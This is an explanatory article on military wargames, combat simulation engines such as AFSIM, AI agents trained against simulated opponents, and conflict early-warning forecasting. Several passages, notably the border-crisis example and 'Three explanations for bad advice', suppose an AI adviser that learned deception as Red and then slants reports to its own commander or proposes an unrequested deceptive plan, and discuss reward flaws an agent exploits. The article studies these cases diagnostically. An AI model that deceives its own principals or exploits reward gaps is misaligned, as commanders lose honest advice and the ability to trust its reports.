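# Military simulation, predictive defence and AI trained to defeat an opponent

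## What military wargames and predictive-defence systems do

A military wargame is a structured exercise in which people play the sides in a simulated conflict, make decisions and deal with the consequences. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and look for holes in their plans. They also run computer simulations of combat and operate warning systems that estimate what an opponent is about to do. For most of the history of these tools, people had to supply the opponent's side, either by playing it or by guessing its next move. Software can now play the opponent, draft plans, judge who won an engagement or advise the person making a decision, and some of it learned to do this by fighting simulated battles repeatedly. Researchers and defence ministries therefore want to know whether habits a program learns while beating a simulated enemy carry over to its behaviour outside the simulation.

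### Wargames, simulations and forecasts

GAO's *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, follows American joint doctrine in defining a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. No actual forces move in a wargame, unlike in a military exercise. By convention, one's own side is Blue and the opponent is Red. A wargame also needs a way to decide what happens when their moves collide. This is called adjudication, and an umpire can do it by judgement, with a rulebook or with a computer.

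Human players matter to the definition of a wargame, though official wording has not always included them. NATO defines a war game as a simulation of a military operation, as did an older American definition that the Naval Postgraduate School reproduces. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) departs from NATO's definition by putting the players' decisions at the centre.

A simulation is a model run forward through time. The model might represent a tank's rate of fire or a brigade's fuel consumption, and it can run on dice and a printed table instead of a computer. Many wargames contain a simulation. The simulation engine is the software that represents the forces and terrain and computes what happens when they act. The UK Ministry of Defence insists that the engine is not the wargame. *Forging Wargamers*, a book on military education, illustrates the difference by noting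 that we learn very little about soccer from a model of how a ball moves.

A forecast is a claim about the real world that anyone can check afterwards, ideally with a probability and a date, such as a 30% chance that Red's troops will cross the border within ten days. Wargames don't produce such probabilities. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that they can show an event is plausible but not that it is probable, and that people can easily draw false lessons from a single run. Simulations do produce numbers, often to several decimal places, but "Blue held the bridge in 800 of 1,000 runs" is a fact about the model. A commander can apply it to a real bridge only if somebody has validated the model, meaning checked that it represents the world well enough for that use.

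In practice, exploring and predicting can overlap. During the Second World War, a Royal Navy unit gamed night attacks on convoys and concluded that German submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships, not firing from outside as the navy had assumed. It took later evidence from the sea to confirm this theory. Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that the US Navy's games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks.

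"Predictive defence" is a loose label for systems that combine these tools to forecast an opponent's actions, or simulate them in advance, to guide a military response. One Atlantic Council article goes further and predicts that software, if carefully constrained and validated, will simulate an adversary's reasoning in real time. It describes the ability to predict and outpace the adversary's decisions as a possible decisive advantage.

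### From Kriegsspiel to language models

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer, von Reiswitz, and his son wrote the rules for Kriegsspiel ("wargame"), a game of manoeuvring troops on a map. The chief of the Prussian general staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and introduced it to the army, and other countries copied it. The US Naval War College made wargaming part of officer training in 1887. A British wargame in 1905 tested the Admiralty's assumption that it could ship the army to the Continent in seven days. In the game, the crossing took 34 days.

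After 1945, the apparent success of operational research (the mathematical study of military problems) drew attention away from wargames, and in the late 1960s the US defence secretary Robert McNamara ordered computer simulations to reduce human subjectivity, according to a timeline in *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), a call for reform by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Large games with human players came back after he left. *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* (Davis and Bracken, 2022) proposed using AI both to help human players and as an agent inside simulations. Both uses now exist in some form. CSIAC's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes work by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory to add language models to AFSIM, a simulation framework in common military use. At the US Army War College, instructors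 are building a game based on nineteenth-century Kriegsspiel in which a language model compares the two sides' plans and recommends an outcome to the human adjudicators, War Room (2026) reports. In the first trial, the instructors gave the model no criteria, and it produced its own, including risk against decisiveness.

(The American ministry that pays for much of this work has two names in current use. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes "Department of War", while the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026) still has "Department of Defense" on its title page.)

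Wargamers disagree about whether a game without people is a wargame. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, call the idea a category error. They argue that a wargame collects evidence about human judgement under pressure, whereas a match between two language models yields evidence about language models. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* makes a practical case for artificial players, because generals are busy and Chinese or Russian officials are unlikely to attend a game at a Washington think tank. Worman and Rooney (2025), of the research institute RAND, accept AI where other tools can check its results, but fear a "mirage of knowledge" when it impersonates an enemy leader.

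A cheap substitute for a Russian general is useful only if it behaves like one, so the cost argument is sound but doesn't answer the objection. In the two-move game in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), simulated players and human experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions, and the results for the rest depended partly on which model was used.

### How the software learns

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. A prompt is the text that gives the model a particular task. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. Some agents are built around a language model, while others are much smaller programs that do only one thing, such as steer a simulated aircraft.

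Many agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the training program gives it a number (the reward) for the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more likely. If the task is to defend a bridge, the reward might be 1 when Blue still holds the bridge at the end and 0 when it doesn't. After enough repetitions, the agent has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down how to win, but this also means the agent may win in ways that nobody has examined.

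In GhostPlay, a simulated battlefield with terrain data as fine as 10 centimetres, the opposing side, Red, also learns rather than following a script. *Are You REDy?* describes a loop in which one side finds a successful policy, the other learns to counter it, and the first has to adapt again. This is adversarial training in the sense of training to defeat an opponent. Engineers also use the phrase for hardening a model against inputs designed to fool it. In self-play, a common version of the first kind, an agent trains against copies of itself.

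Generalisation means applying learned behaviour to situations that were not in the training. Training in simulation is useful only if the behaviour generalises, because no real battle will match a simulated one. If an agent learns in one valley to pin an enemy from the front and go round the side, its designers want it to do the same in the next valley. Suppose that a language model trained as Red learns that misleading Blue wins games, and later, as an adviser on Blue's staff, starts slanting its reports to its own commander. That would also be generalisation, but of a kind that no one wanted. The reward counted only wins, so it did not train the model to limit deception to Red's role and be honest as an adviser.

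### A border crisis, step by step

The following crisis is invented, and so are its numbers. Blue and Red share a river with one bridge that can carry tanks.

**Data.** Over three days, Blue's satellites photograph fuel trucks and a field hospital on Red's bank, and radio traffic rises. Image-recognition software counts the vehicles, and a language model condenses several hundred reports into two pages. Armed forces already use AI for this sort of work. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) cites reports that the US military had put Claude, Anthropic's language model, into its Maven Smart System to help analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. Blue could be misled if some of the trucks are decoys, or if the summary leaves out the one report that contradicts the others.

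In a warning system, a forecasting model might compare a military build-up with earlier ones and estimate a 30% chance that forces will cross the border within ten days, compared with 3% in an ordinary ten-day period. A duty officer then has to decide whether the forecast justifies waking someone.

**Simulated responses.** Blue's planners list what Red might do and how Blue could respond. Each possible response is called a course of action. One is to reinforce the bridge openly, and another is to keep the reserves out of sight, 20 kilometres back. The simulation engine runs a Red attack against each one 1,000 times, with a learning agent or a language model controlling Red. Blue keeps the bridge in 800 runs if it reinforces and in 650 if it keeps the reserves back.

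Much depends on who, or what, plays Red. Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, stress that a wrong prediction of the enemy's course of action affects every plan based on it. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) found that off-the-shelf language models playing Red in a game about Arctic defence tended to behave too rationally. They could understate a leader's psychology and the volatility of a regime's politics, even though the designers had given them a basic weighting of Russian priorities. A Blue staff that practises against such a Red prepares for an enemy that may be more rational than the real one.

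**Ranking.** Software scores the two courses of action and puts open reinforcement first. A language model writes a paragraph explaining why. The score depends on weights, such as how many casualties a bridge is worth, that somebody chose, perhaps years earlier and for a different river.

In the last step, the commander reads one page and decides what to do. The earlier steps form a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a human gives the order. AI serves here only as an adviser that answers the commander's questions, and a commander who is tired and short of time may not ask many.

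Multiplying the forecast by the simulation results on the commander's page can give a misleading ranking. A 30% chance of attack times a 20% chance of losing the bridge gives a 6% risk for open reinforcement, against 10.5% (30% times 35%) for holding back. This calculation wrongly treats the simulator's frequencies as real probabilities, and it assumes that Red will not react to what Blue does. The 30% forecast described Red before it had seen Blue's tanks arrive at the river. If seeing them persuades Red to strike first, and the chance of attack rises to 60%, open reinforcement carries a 12% risk and becomes worse than holding back. If seeing them deters Red, the risk falls below 6%. The ranking therefore depends on how Red would respond to the reinforcement, which neither the forecast nor the simulation estimated and the commander's page does not show.

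Real planning follows much the same order. In the U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook*, planners analyse the mission, then develop, wargame and compare courses of action before one is approved. Park and colleagues propose a design for automating that sequence, but they concede that secrecy leaves little public evidence on how well any complete system works.

The closest public parallel to the invented crisis is an American experiment of July 2021, the third in a series called the Global Information Dominance Experiments. The Watch (2021) reported that its three stages dealt with early warning, the rapid development of options for deterrence, and a software tool called Matchmaker for deterrence and defence options. Real military assets responded to simulated threats. General Glen VanHerck, who led the command that ran the experiment, spoke of seeing "days in advance".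 Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021) reported his claim that AI had cut the commander's decision cycle from days to minutes in some instances. VanHerck was describing his own command's experiment, and his claims are mostly about speed. If the simulated opponent, Red, is modelled badly, a faster process produces the resulting mistake sooner.

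### Three explanations for bad advice

Suppose the adviser in the border crisis recommends a plan nobody asked for, in which Blue announces a withdrawal, waits for Red to relax, and attacks during the talks. The staff are alarmed and want to know where the plan came from.

The deception may have come from a flawed simulator or a flawed reward. Perhaps the engine represents Red as believing every public announcement, and the reward counts captured ground but not broken agreements. Lying then carries no penalty, and an agent that searches for high scores will find it. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that games can teach human players false lessons too, by overstating or understating the consequences of an action. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* mentions a US Army air-defence unit that built its own AI tool after noticing that its wargame's mechanics gave unrealistic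 casualty estimates. If this explanation is right, the agent exploited a gap in the rules and need not have any general tendency to deceive.

A model's escalation could also come from its prompt and general training, without any combat training. Panda and Reddie point out that published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and coercion and has rather little on calming a crisis, so a model that learned from it may resort to threats. The prompt can matter as much. In the few runs that War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes, a simulated border dispute turned nuclear only after the Red side received an explicit objective to settle it on its own terms.

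Another possible explanation is that adversarial training changed the model. It would have learned to deceive over thousands of games as Red, where deception was rewarded, and continued to do so in a job where it was supposed to be honest. This is a much stronger claim than the others because it says that the training caused behaviour outside the game. An unpleasant recommendation on a screen cannot establish that by itself, since any of these explanations could account for the same sentence.

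Changing one thing at a time helps distinguish the explanations. If engineers repair the simulator and retrain the agent, and the false withdrawal stops appearing, the simulator's flaw probably caused it. If the staff reword the prompt and the advice becomes ordinary, that points to the prompt, though not conclusively, since a habit from training might appear only under certain prompts. To test whether adversarial training had an effect, the engineers need a copy of the model from before that training. They ask both versions the same question many times in a setting unrelated to the game. If the older copy proposes to lie about as often, the adversarial training didn't introduce that behaviour.

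The causes can also combine. An agent might first learn to lie because of a flaw in the simulator and then lie in other settings too. Repairing the simulator would then not correct the copy already in use on Blue's staff.

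## How a simulation computes the outcome of a battle

In the invented river crisis, Blue kept the bridge in 800 of 1,000 runs. A simulation engine produces such a figure by running the same battle 1,000 times with different random draws and counting the results. AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling, is a useful example because so much American work runs on it, including GenWar, the Johns Hopkins laboratory's project to add language models. The Air Force Research Laboratory maintains AFSIM and gives it free to US agencies and eligible defence firms. DSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre, reports that users compare weapon concepts and refine tactics with AFSIM, and use the results to help decide what to buy.

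### From a radar contact to a percentage

Suppose Blue sends a drone to photograph Red's bank of the river, where Red has a missile battery. An analyst first builds the entities, which AFSIM calls platforms. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Advanced Framework for Simulation Integration & Modeling* (2022) lists the components of a platform as sensors, movers and weapons. The drone gets a camera and a mover that sets its speed and how sharply it can turn. The battery gets a radar and some missiles. The analyst also writes a script for each platform's behaviour, such as "fire when a hostile aircraft comes within 30 kilometres". The analyst can choose how detailed to make each part. For example, the radar can be a physics calculation or a circle on the map inside which Red sees everything.

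The simulated clock then starts, and the engine moves the drone along its route and works out whether the radar detects it. Platforms in AFSIM act on what they have perceived, which may differ from what is on the map. If the drone drops behind a hill, the battery may lose track of it or go on tracking a decoy.

Hillstrom (2025), in *Advanced Analytics for Space-enabled Kill-webs (AASK)*, explains that simulations on this scale use probability to settle events such as the battery firing at the drone. The engine usually doesn't calculate how fragments strike a wing. Instead, analysts use physical tests or a more detailed simulation to produce a table that gives the chance that a certain weapon destroys a certain target under certain conditions. If the table gives 0.7 for this missile against this drone, the engine draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the drone is destroyed if the number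 is below 0.7. The result affects the rest of the battle, because Blue gets its photographs and moves its tanks if the drone survives, and otherwise has to guess.

Some of the numbers in these tables do not come from tests. Hillstrom notes that for a weapon that exists only as a design, analysts enter the probability specified in the programme's requirements. This is a fair way to estimate what the weapon would be worth if it worked as promised, but it is not evidence that it will. A buyer who treats a good result as support for the weapon is reasoning in a circle, because the result depends on assuming that the weapon meets its requirements.

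One run is weak evidence, since the missile might have missed by luck. Analysts therefore use the Monte Carlo method, repeating the scenario many times with a different seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. If the radar finds the drone 90% of the time and the missile then hits 70% of the time, Blue should lose the drone in 63% of runs, and 1,000 runs will nearly always give a count within about 30 of 630. An analyst could work out that percentage by hand, but not the outcome of a battle between 200 platforms that react to each other. Wargames refereed by people can't be repeated in this way. *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming* (Heckmann, 2026) quotes Thomas Lawhead, an Air Force official, as saying that weeks of play produce a "'Monte Carlo' of one".

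The last step is to summarise the results. Johns Hopkins APL's older air-defence simulation, for example, totals the kills, the "leakers" that get through and the defended assets that they hit. Hillstrom complains that the results of AFSIM studies often end up as a bar chart with error bars. An average can hide opposing effects. If a new radar improves one part of a mission by 20% and makes another 20% worse, the final score barely changes. He proposes recording the sequence of situations in every run and counting how often each leads to the next. In a three-run illustration, situation 1 led twice to situation 2 and once to situation 3, giving estimated probabilities of two thirds and one third. With enough runs, an analyst could find when missions begin to fail. He reports early results on a simple mission and sets 2027 as the target for comparing two technologies this way.

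The error bars measure only the random variation between runs. If the missile's true chance of a hit is 0.4 but the simulation uses 0.7, a million more runs will only narrow the error bars around a wrong answer.

### Lanchester's square law and one wrong number

A much older and simpler model shows how badly a single wrong number can mislead. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle with two equations. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red units still fighting, and let b and r be the rates at which one Blue or one Red unit destroys enemies. Then

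dB/dt = −rR  and  dR/dt = −bB

Each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. Multiplying the first equation by bB and the second by rR makes both right-hand sides −brBR. Subtracting one from the other then shows that bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle. Under this result, called the square law, doubling the quality of a force doubles its fighting strength, but doubling its size quadruples it.

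If 100 Blue units fight 80 equally effective Red units, the constant is 100² − 80² = 3,600. Its square root is 60, so about 60 Blue units are left when the last Red one is destroyed. If each unit destroys 0.01 enemy units a minute, the battle takes about 110 minutes. A staff choosing between fighting at the river and withdrawing would probably recommend fighting.

Now suppose that everything else in the model stays the same, but Red has better ammunition than Blue's intelligence officers believed, and each Red unit is really 1.6 times as effective as a Blue one. Red's strength is 1.6 × 80² = 10,240 against Blue's 10,000. Dividing the difference of 240 by 1.6 gives 150, and the square root of 150 is the number of units Red has left, about 12. Blue loses all 100 of its units, so the staff should have recommended withdrawing.

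Blue loses if Red's effectiveness is more than (100/80)², or about 1.56, times Blue's. At 1.5, Blue wins with 20 units left. At 1.6, less than 7% higher, Blue is wiped out. If the staff can only place Red's effectiveness somewhere between 1 and 2 times Blue's, the possible results range from a Blue victory with 60 units left to a Red victory with 37. An honest summary would give that whole range, but the commander's page in the river crisis had only one figure for each course of action.

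Under this law, splitting a force also weakens it. If the two sides are equally effective but Blue sends its 100 units in two groups of 50, one after the other, Red has about 62 units left after the first fight and 37 after the second. Blue loses a battle that it would have won comfortably by sending all 100 units at once.

Lanchester's equations simplify real fights by assuming that every unit can see and shoot at the enemy, that units switch fire instantly from a destroyed target to a live one, and that nobody runs away. AFSIM drops some of these assumptions by following each platform separately, and with random draws each side would win some of the runs near the tipping point of 1.56. But the kill probabilities in its tables serve the same purpose as b and r, and they have to be accurate.

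### Why learning agents train in simplified worlds

A learning agent needs far more battles than an analyst does because it starts by acting more or less at random. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, tried to fit this learning into the few hours a junior army leader has for planning. AGAMOTTO is a prototype that copies a leader's map into a simulator and lets an agent look for a better plan. The test put a squad of about ten soldiers against an enemy squad of the same size in a digital copy of a training village in California. It ran on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, and Corbett allowed six hours at most. Training took 3.8 hours at 50 times normal speed, or about 190 hours of simulated time, and the agent never found a way to destroy the enemy squad.

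The agent's scores had still settled at a respectable level. It received a reward of 0.002 for each decision that took the squad closer to the enemy. If it earned this on all 5,000 steps of an episode, the total would be 10, about what it would get for wiping out the enemy. Corbett thinks the agent settled too early on a strategy that was only better than similar ones. The rewards for approaching the enemy may have helped to keep it there, though the experiment didn't test this separately. Of five versions of the training, only the one without rewards for individual kills and losses recorded any enemy kills.

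In the simulated village, soldiers could not enter buildings or take cover in them, and the squad could not call for artillery or send scouts ahead. Corbett also left out vehicles, aircraft and weather. He still considers the simulation useful for estimating how long a march will take or at what range shooting might start. This is reasonable because neither depends much on what happens inside buildings.

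Adding detail makes learning slower still. Twelve platforms with only six yes-or-no properties each have 2⁷² possible combined states (nearly 5 × 10²¹), though a simulation visits only a small part of them. Hillstrom reports that processing time and memory limited earlier reinforcement-learning analyses in AFSIM to one against one or two against two. *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning* (2025) compared AFSIM with the video game StarCraft II. AFSIM generally ran better than StarCraft II with five agents a side but fell behind with twenty as the number of actions grew. Military simulators may also need additional software before an agent can use them. Goecks and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, had to build an interface for a simulator called OpSim so that a learning program could read the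 situation and give orders.

One answer is to train agents in a faster substitute for the simulator. *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning* (Mukherji, Parkar and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of logical rules that ran up to 1,000 times as fast as AFSIM and StarCraft II. When the researchers moved agents trained on the rules into the two larger programs, the agents' win rates differed by less than 3%. However, the game was a board of 64 squares with two bases and some mountains, and the researchers had built that same small game inside AFSIM. The test shows that the rules copied this game well, but the game hardly used AFSIM's detailed sensors and weapons, so the test cannot show that an agent could handle them without having trained on them.

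To make a simulation faster, engineers tend to leave out whatever is hard to put in a table. An engine can count fuel and ammunition, given enough computing power. Morale is harder to model, because engineers can measure on a test range how often a missile hits a drone, but not how often a cold and frightened company surrenders. In Lanchester's model, the Red units fight until none are left. Engineers also leave out politics, so no ally closes its airspace halfway through a run and no government accepts a ceasefire.

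If an engine does not model civilians, it penalizes shelling a crowded street no more than shelling an empty field, so training in it does not teach an agent to prefer the field.

### WarMatrix and the search for speed

In November 2025, the US Air Force asked companies what they could offer for faster wargaming. An updated copy of the notice, the Department of the Air Force's *HAF/A5 Advanced Wargaming and Simulation Technologies for Integrated Force Design* (2026), describes simulation "ideally" running up to 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a 30-day campaign would take a little over four minutes to simulate, and 1,000 repeats on one machine would take about three days. At the speed of Corbett's village, a single campaign would take more than 14 hours.

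In the notice, the Air Force also requests learning agents that can play a realistic adversary, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (2025) reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* interpreted the 10,000-fold figure as 10,000 simulations for every decision, but the wording of the notice doesn't support that reading. Under either reading, the figure is a goal. Nobody has published a demonstration of 10,000-fold speed, and in April 2026 the Air Force added that it did not then intend to invite bids.

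WarMatrix, the system behind the notice, was first used in March 2026 at GE 26, a two-week wargame in Alexandria, Virginia. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) reports that more than 150 people took part and completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of the imagined war. The game therefore covered roughly a week of war in two weeks, but this isn't a fair test of the engine, because people spend most of a wargame thinking, arguing and writing orders. The pace suggests that a much faster engine would speed up the repeats and side experiments far more than the game itself.

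The Air Force also promises transparency and "realistic operational conditions" in its release. In *WarMatrix*, a set of U.S. Air Force briefing slides, AFSIM generates the outcomes. The slides report that users cut the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans by 70% to 80%. The baseline for that figure is unclear, because the slides put the old process at 12 to 18 months, while Lawhead spoke of six months to a year for preparing the two sides. Neither document reports a test of whether the answers were better. Stassis (2026), writing for Military Times, repeats the release and adds no outside check. The organiser's count of participants and moves is simple enough to accept, but the claims of realism and time saved need independent measurement.

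Officials have also given different accounts of the referee's job. Lawhead said in January that the system could adjudicate "instead of humans", but according to the release after the game, human judgement stays central to adjudication. The slides list logistics and land forces among the lines of development on a schedule running to 2032, so these areas were probably less developed in the version at GE 26 than they are meant to be in the finished system.

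### What the Naval War College found in Global 21

*Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, 2026), a more candid account from the US Navy, describes Global 21, a wargame that the Naval War College ran for the commander of the Pacific Fleet. More than 700 participants took part over nine days of 20 hours each. A set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped to decide whether each side could find and track some of the other's ships. Compton et al. judge that the tools made these results more realistic. This was a sensible use of simulation, since whether a radar can detect a ship depends largely on physics.

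Virtual Wizard made the college's games considerably harder to run. In the usual games, players write orders and experts work out the results, often overnight, before the next turn. Virtual Wizard needed human decisions while it was running. It also needed each ship's exact course, speed and number of missiles fired, details that an admiral running a fleet leaves to others. The college therefore appointed some players to a "Battle Watch" that made these decisions minute by minute, and analysts then had to separate the Watch's choices from the commanders'. Compton and colleagues warn that designers may start to fit turns around a model's running time, or to ask only questions that the model can process. They also found that such a game needs people who can operate the model and people who can tell whether its output makes military sense, and few can do both.

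The college also tried using language models and a tool called MAGE to analyse the game during play. They described events well but were unreliable at identifying which ones mattered. One adjudicator might identify a ship by its hull number and another by its name, and the importance of a decision might only become clear several turns later. Some of the difficulty came from the records, so the organisers recommend common labels and time-stamped decisions, which would also help human analysts. The MAGE in the WarMatrix slides is apparently the same tool, since the Air Force Wargaming Institute developed the version in Global 21.

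Compton and colleagues limit these findings to the tools they used, on a secure network, with the data this game produced. Two of the three had already argued in 2025 that too much technology can ruin a wargame, so they may have been more likely than most to notice its drawbacks. Still, they ran the game, plan to keep using MAGE, and say specifically what went wrong, so their account seems more credible than an announcement that everything went well.

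### Who checks the engine

Before the Global 21 war game, Philip Costello, a navy engineer whose group had modelled earlier games in the series, told the navy's ship and weapons command (NAVSEA) that simulation gives "hard data" on what "most likely will happen". The US defence department has a procedure for deciding when a model can support such a claim about the real world. Its Instruction 5000.61 divides the work into verification, validation and accreditation.

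Verification establishes that the software does what its designers specified. If the design calls for Lanchester's equations and the program returns 60 survivors for 100 against 80, it passes. Validation establishes how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use, which includes finding out whether Red's effectiveness is 1 or 1.6. A program without bugs can still recommend the wrong plan if the model is inaccurate. Accreditation is an official's decision that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

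Accreditation covers one stated use because an error that is harmless in that use can matter greatly in another. Suppose that an AFSIM scenario makes every Red missile too accurate. An analyst comparing two Blue aircraft might still rank them correctly, because the error affects both. But a planner who used the scenario to estimate how many aircraft would return would be badly wrong. A blanket approval of AFSIM would mean especially little, because AFSIM is a framework into which each team loads its own platforms, tables and scripts. Stellar Science's *AFSIM*, a contractor's description of its work, mentions adding tests and reference material to give users a stronger basis for verification and validation.

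A combat model approved for officers' wargames shouldn't be treated as approved for training an AI agent. Officers are likely to try a few dozen plausible plans and dismiss an absurd result. The agent may try millions of odd plans and keep whatever scores well, so the model has to be accurate in many more situations.

Some parts of a battle simulation can be checked directly. If a missile hits in 35 of 50 test shots, its chance of a hit under the test conditions is probably between 0.57 and 0.83. Compton and colleagues want the communities that own the weapons and write the tactics to keep these figures current, because a wargaming department can't validate everything alone. Checking the simulation of a whole battle requires comparing it with real battles, but wars between large, modern armed forces are rare, and each happens only once. If an engine gave Blue an 80% chance of winning and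 Blue lost, the estimate may have been wrong, or this may have been one of the 20% of cases in which Blue was expected to lose.

Even a well-recorded battle can mislead the person fitting a model to it. Suppose 100 Blue units fight 80 Red ones, and the only survivors are 12 Red units. Lanchester's law then puts Red's effectiveness at 1.6 times Blue's, whatever the real cause. Red may have had better ammunition, or Blue may have run out of fuel or panicked. The fitted number combines all these effects, so if Blue ran out of fuel, the model will predict the next battle as if the same shortage will happen again.

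More data from the field would help, and a US defence department project could supply some. Ender's Foundry, part of the department's January 2026 AI strategy, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and connect it to development and operations through "sim-dev" and "sim-ops" feedback loops. In principle, engineers could test a new drone's software in the simulator and use flight records to correct the simulator the same day. But the records would describe the enemies that American forces had met, which may not be the ones they most need to model. Every correction also changes the model that an official accredited, so somebody has to decide each time whether the approval still holds.

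## How warning systems forecast an opponent's moves

The duty officer in the river crisis had a forecast of a 30% chance that Red's forces would cross the border within ten days. Intelligence services call this kind of forecasting "indications and warning". They watch for the things an opponent would have to do before attacking, and raise an alarm when enough of them have happened.

### From fuel trucks to an alarm

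Analysts start by choosing indicators, which are signs that should be more common before an attack than at other times. Fuel trucks on Red's bank are an obvious indicator, but armies also move fuel for exercises. A delivery of fresh blood to a field hospital is probably a better one, because blood spoils and few generals would use it for an exercise.

The analysts then collect past as well as current data. Sixty trucks may be alarming or normal for October, and analysts need counts from earlier Octobers that ended peacefully to tell which.

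The indicators also need weights, since a hospital shouldn't count the same as a truck. Experts can set the weights by judgement, or a program can learn them from past cases. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, built a program that learns weights to forecast deaths in armed conflict. It multiplies each possible predictor by a learned number, and the training penalises large numbers, which pushes those for useless predictors towards zero. For each month ahead, the program gives an expected number of deaths and the probability that deaths will reach a set level, which is 25 for a country and one for a small square on the map.

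A warning system raises an alarm when its estimated probability of an attack passes a threshold that somebody chose. With a lower threshold, the system catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

The last step is to test the system on events that came after the data it learned from, because a program can fit the past perfectly by memorising it. Information from the future can enter such a test unnoticed. For example, if a developer labels last March's violence "above average" using an average that includes the following year, the label contains information about later violence. Iacus and colleagues therefore scale each predictor using only what was known on the date of the forecast. Publishing forecasts in advance is a stronger safeguard. *CAST monthly results*, from ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, gives the expected number of violent events in every country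 for the next six four-week periods. The same file lists the numbers observed in past periods, so outsiders can check the forecasts.

A warning system is calibrated if events happen about as often as its forecasts imply. When it gives a 30% chance of attack, an attack should follow about 30% of the time. Its probabilities can't be taken at face value unless it is calibrated, but a calibrated forecast can still be useless. If attacks come in one week out of 1,000, a system that forecasts 0.1% every week is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same forecast whether or not an attack is coming.

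### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that attacks come in one week out of 1,000, and that the warning system catches 90% of them but also raises an alarm in 5% of the weeks without an attack. When the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is only about 2%, though an officer who hears it might well think the chance is 90%.

Over 10,000 weeks there would be 10 attacks, and the system would catch 9 of them. There would also be 9,990 quiet weeks, and it would raise an alarm in about 500 of these. So 9 of roughly 509 alarms would be real. As a formula,

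P(attack | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018

An alarm therefore means about a 1.8% chance of attack. The system is still useful, because an alarm raises the estimated risk about eighteenfold from 0.1% and silence lowers it to about 1 in 9,500. But the duty officer would hear two or three false alarms a year and a real one perhaps once in two decades, and might have stopped responding to alarms by the time a real one came.

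The phrase "false-alarm rate" is ambiguous because people also use it for the share of alarms that turn out to be false. In this example that share is 98%, while the rate as defined above is 5%. Someone selling the system would presumably quote the 5% figure.

An alarm would mean an even chance of attack only if the system cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%, or one false alarm every 21 years. Confirming that rate would take several decades of observation, and in that time the opponent would have changed its equipment, its habits and probably its government.

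Even a 1.8% chance of attack justifies a precaution that would prevent the resulting loss, provided the precaution does less than 1.8% as much harm as the attack would. Cancelling leave for troops at the river probably meets that test. Bombing Red's fuel trucks doesn't, because in about 98 cases out of 100 Blue would be starting a war that nobody else had planned. Even a much higher probability wouldn't settle whether striking first was lawful.

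### Systems with a public record

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run jointly by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), is an unusually open example. It issues forecasts every month for up to three years ahead, according to *VIEWS*, Uppsala's description of the project. PRIO says its inputs include past violence, economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. VIEWS serves humanitarian planners more than generals, and it forecasts where people will die in conflict, not what a particular government will decide. But armed forces seldom publish anything comparable, so its record is some of the best evidence on how well this kind of forecasting works.

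*The Currents of Conflict* (2025) compared VIEWS with a much simpler model that used only the past pattern of violence. Over 36 months, the simple model scored 0.93 on a measure called AUC, but only 0.27 on average precision. AUC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen case with conflict a higher risk than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Average precision is calculated by going down the list of cases from the riskiest, noting at each real conflict what share of the cases so far were real conflicts, and averaging those shares. Guessing would score about as high as the base rate. The gap between the two scores is another result of the base-rate problem. When most places are quiet, a model can rank them very well and still put many peaceful ones near the top.

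The best version of VIEWS, which combined many models and used hundreds more predictors, performed only marginally better than the simple one over the 36 months and worse over the first three. Similarly, Iacus and colleagues found that their own program's short-range forecasts depended mostly on recent violence and violence in neighbouring areas, while slow-moving social and economic conditions added little.

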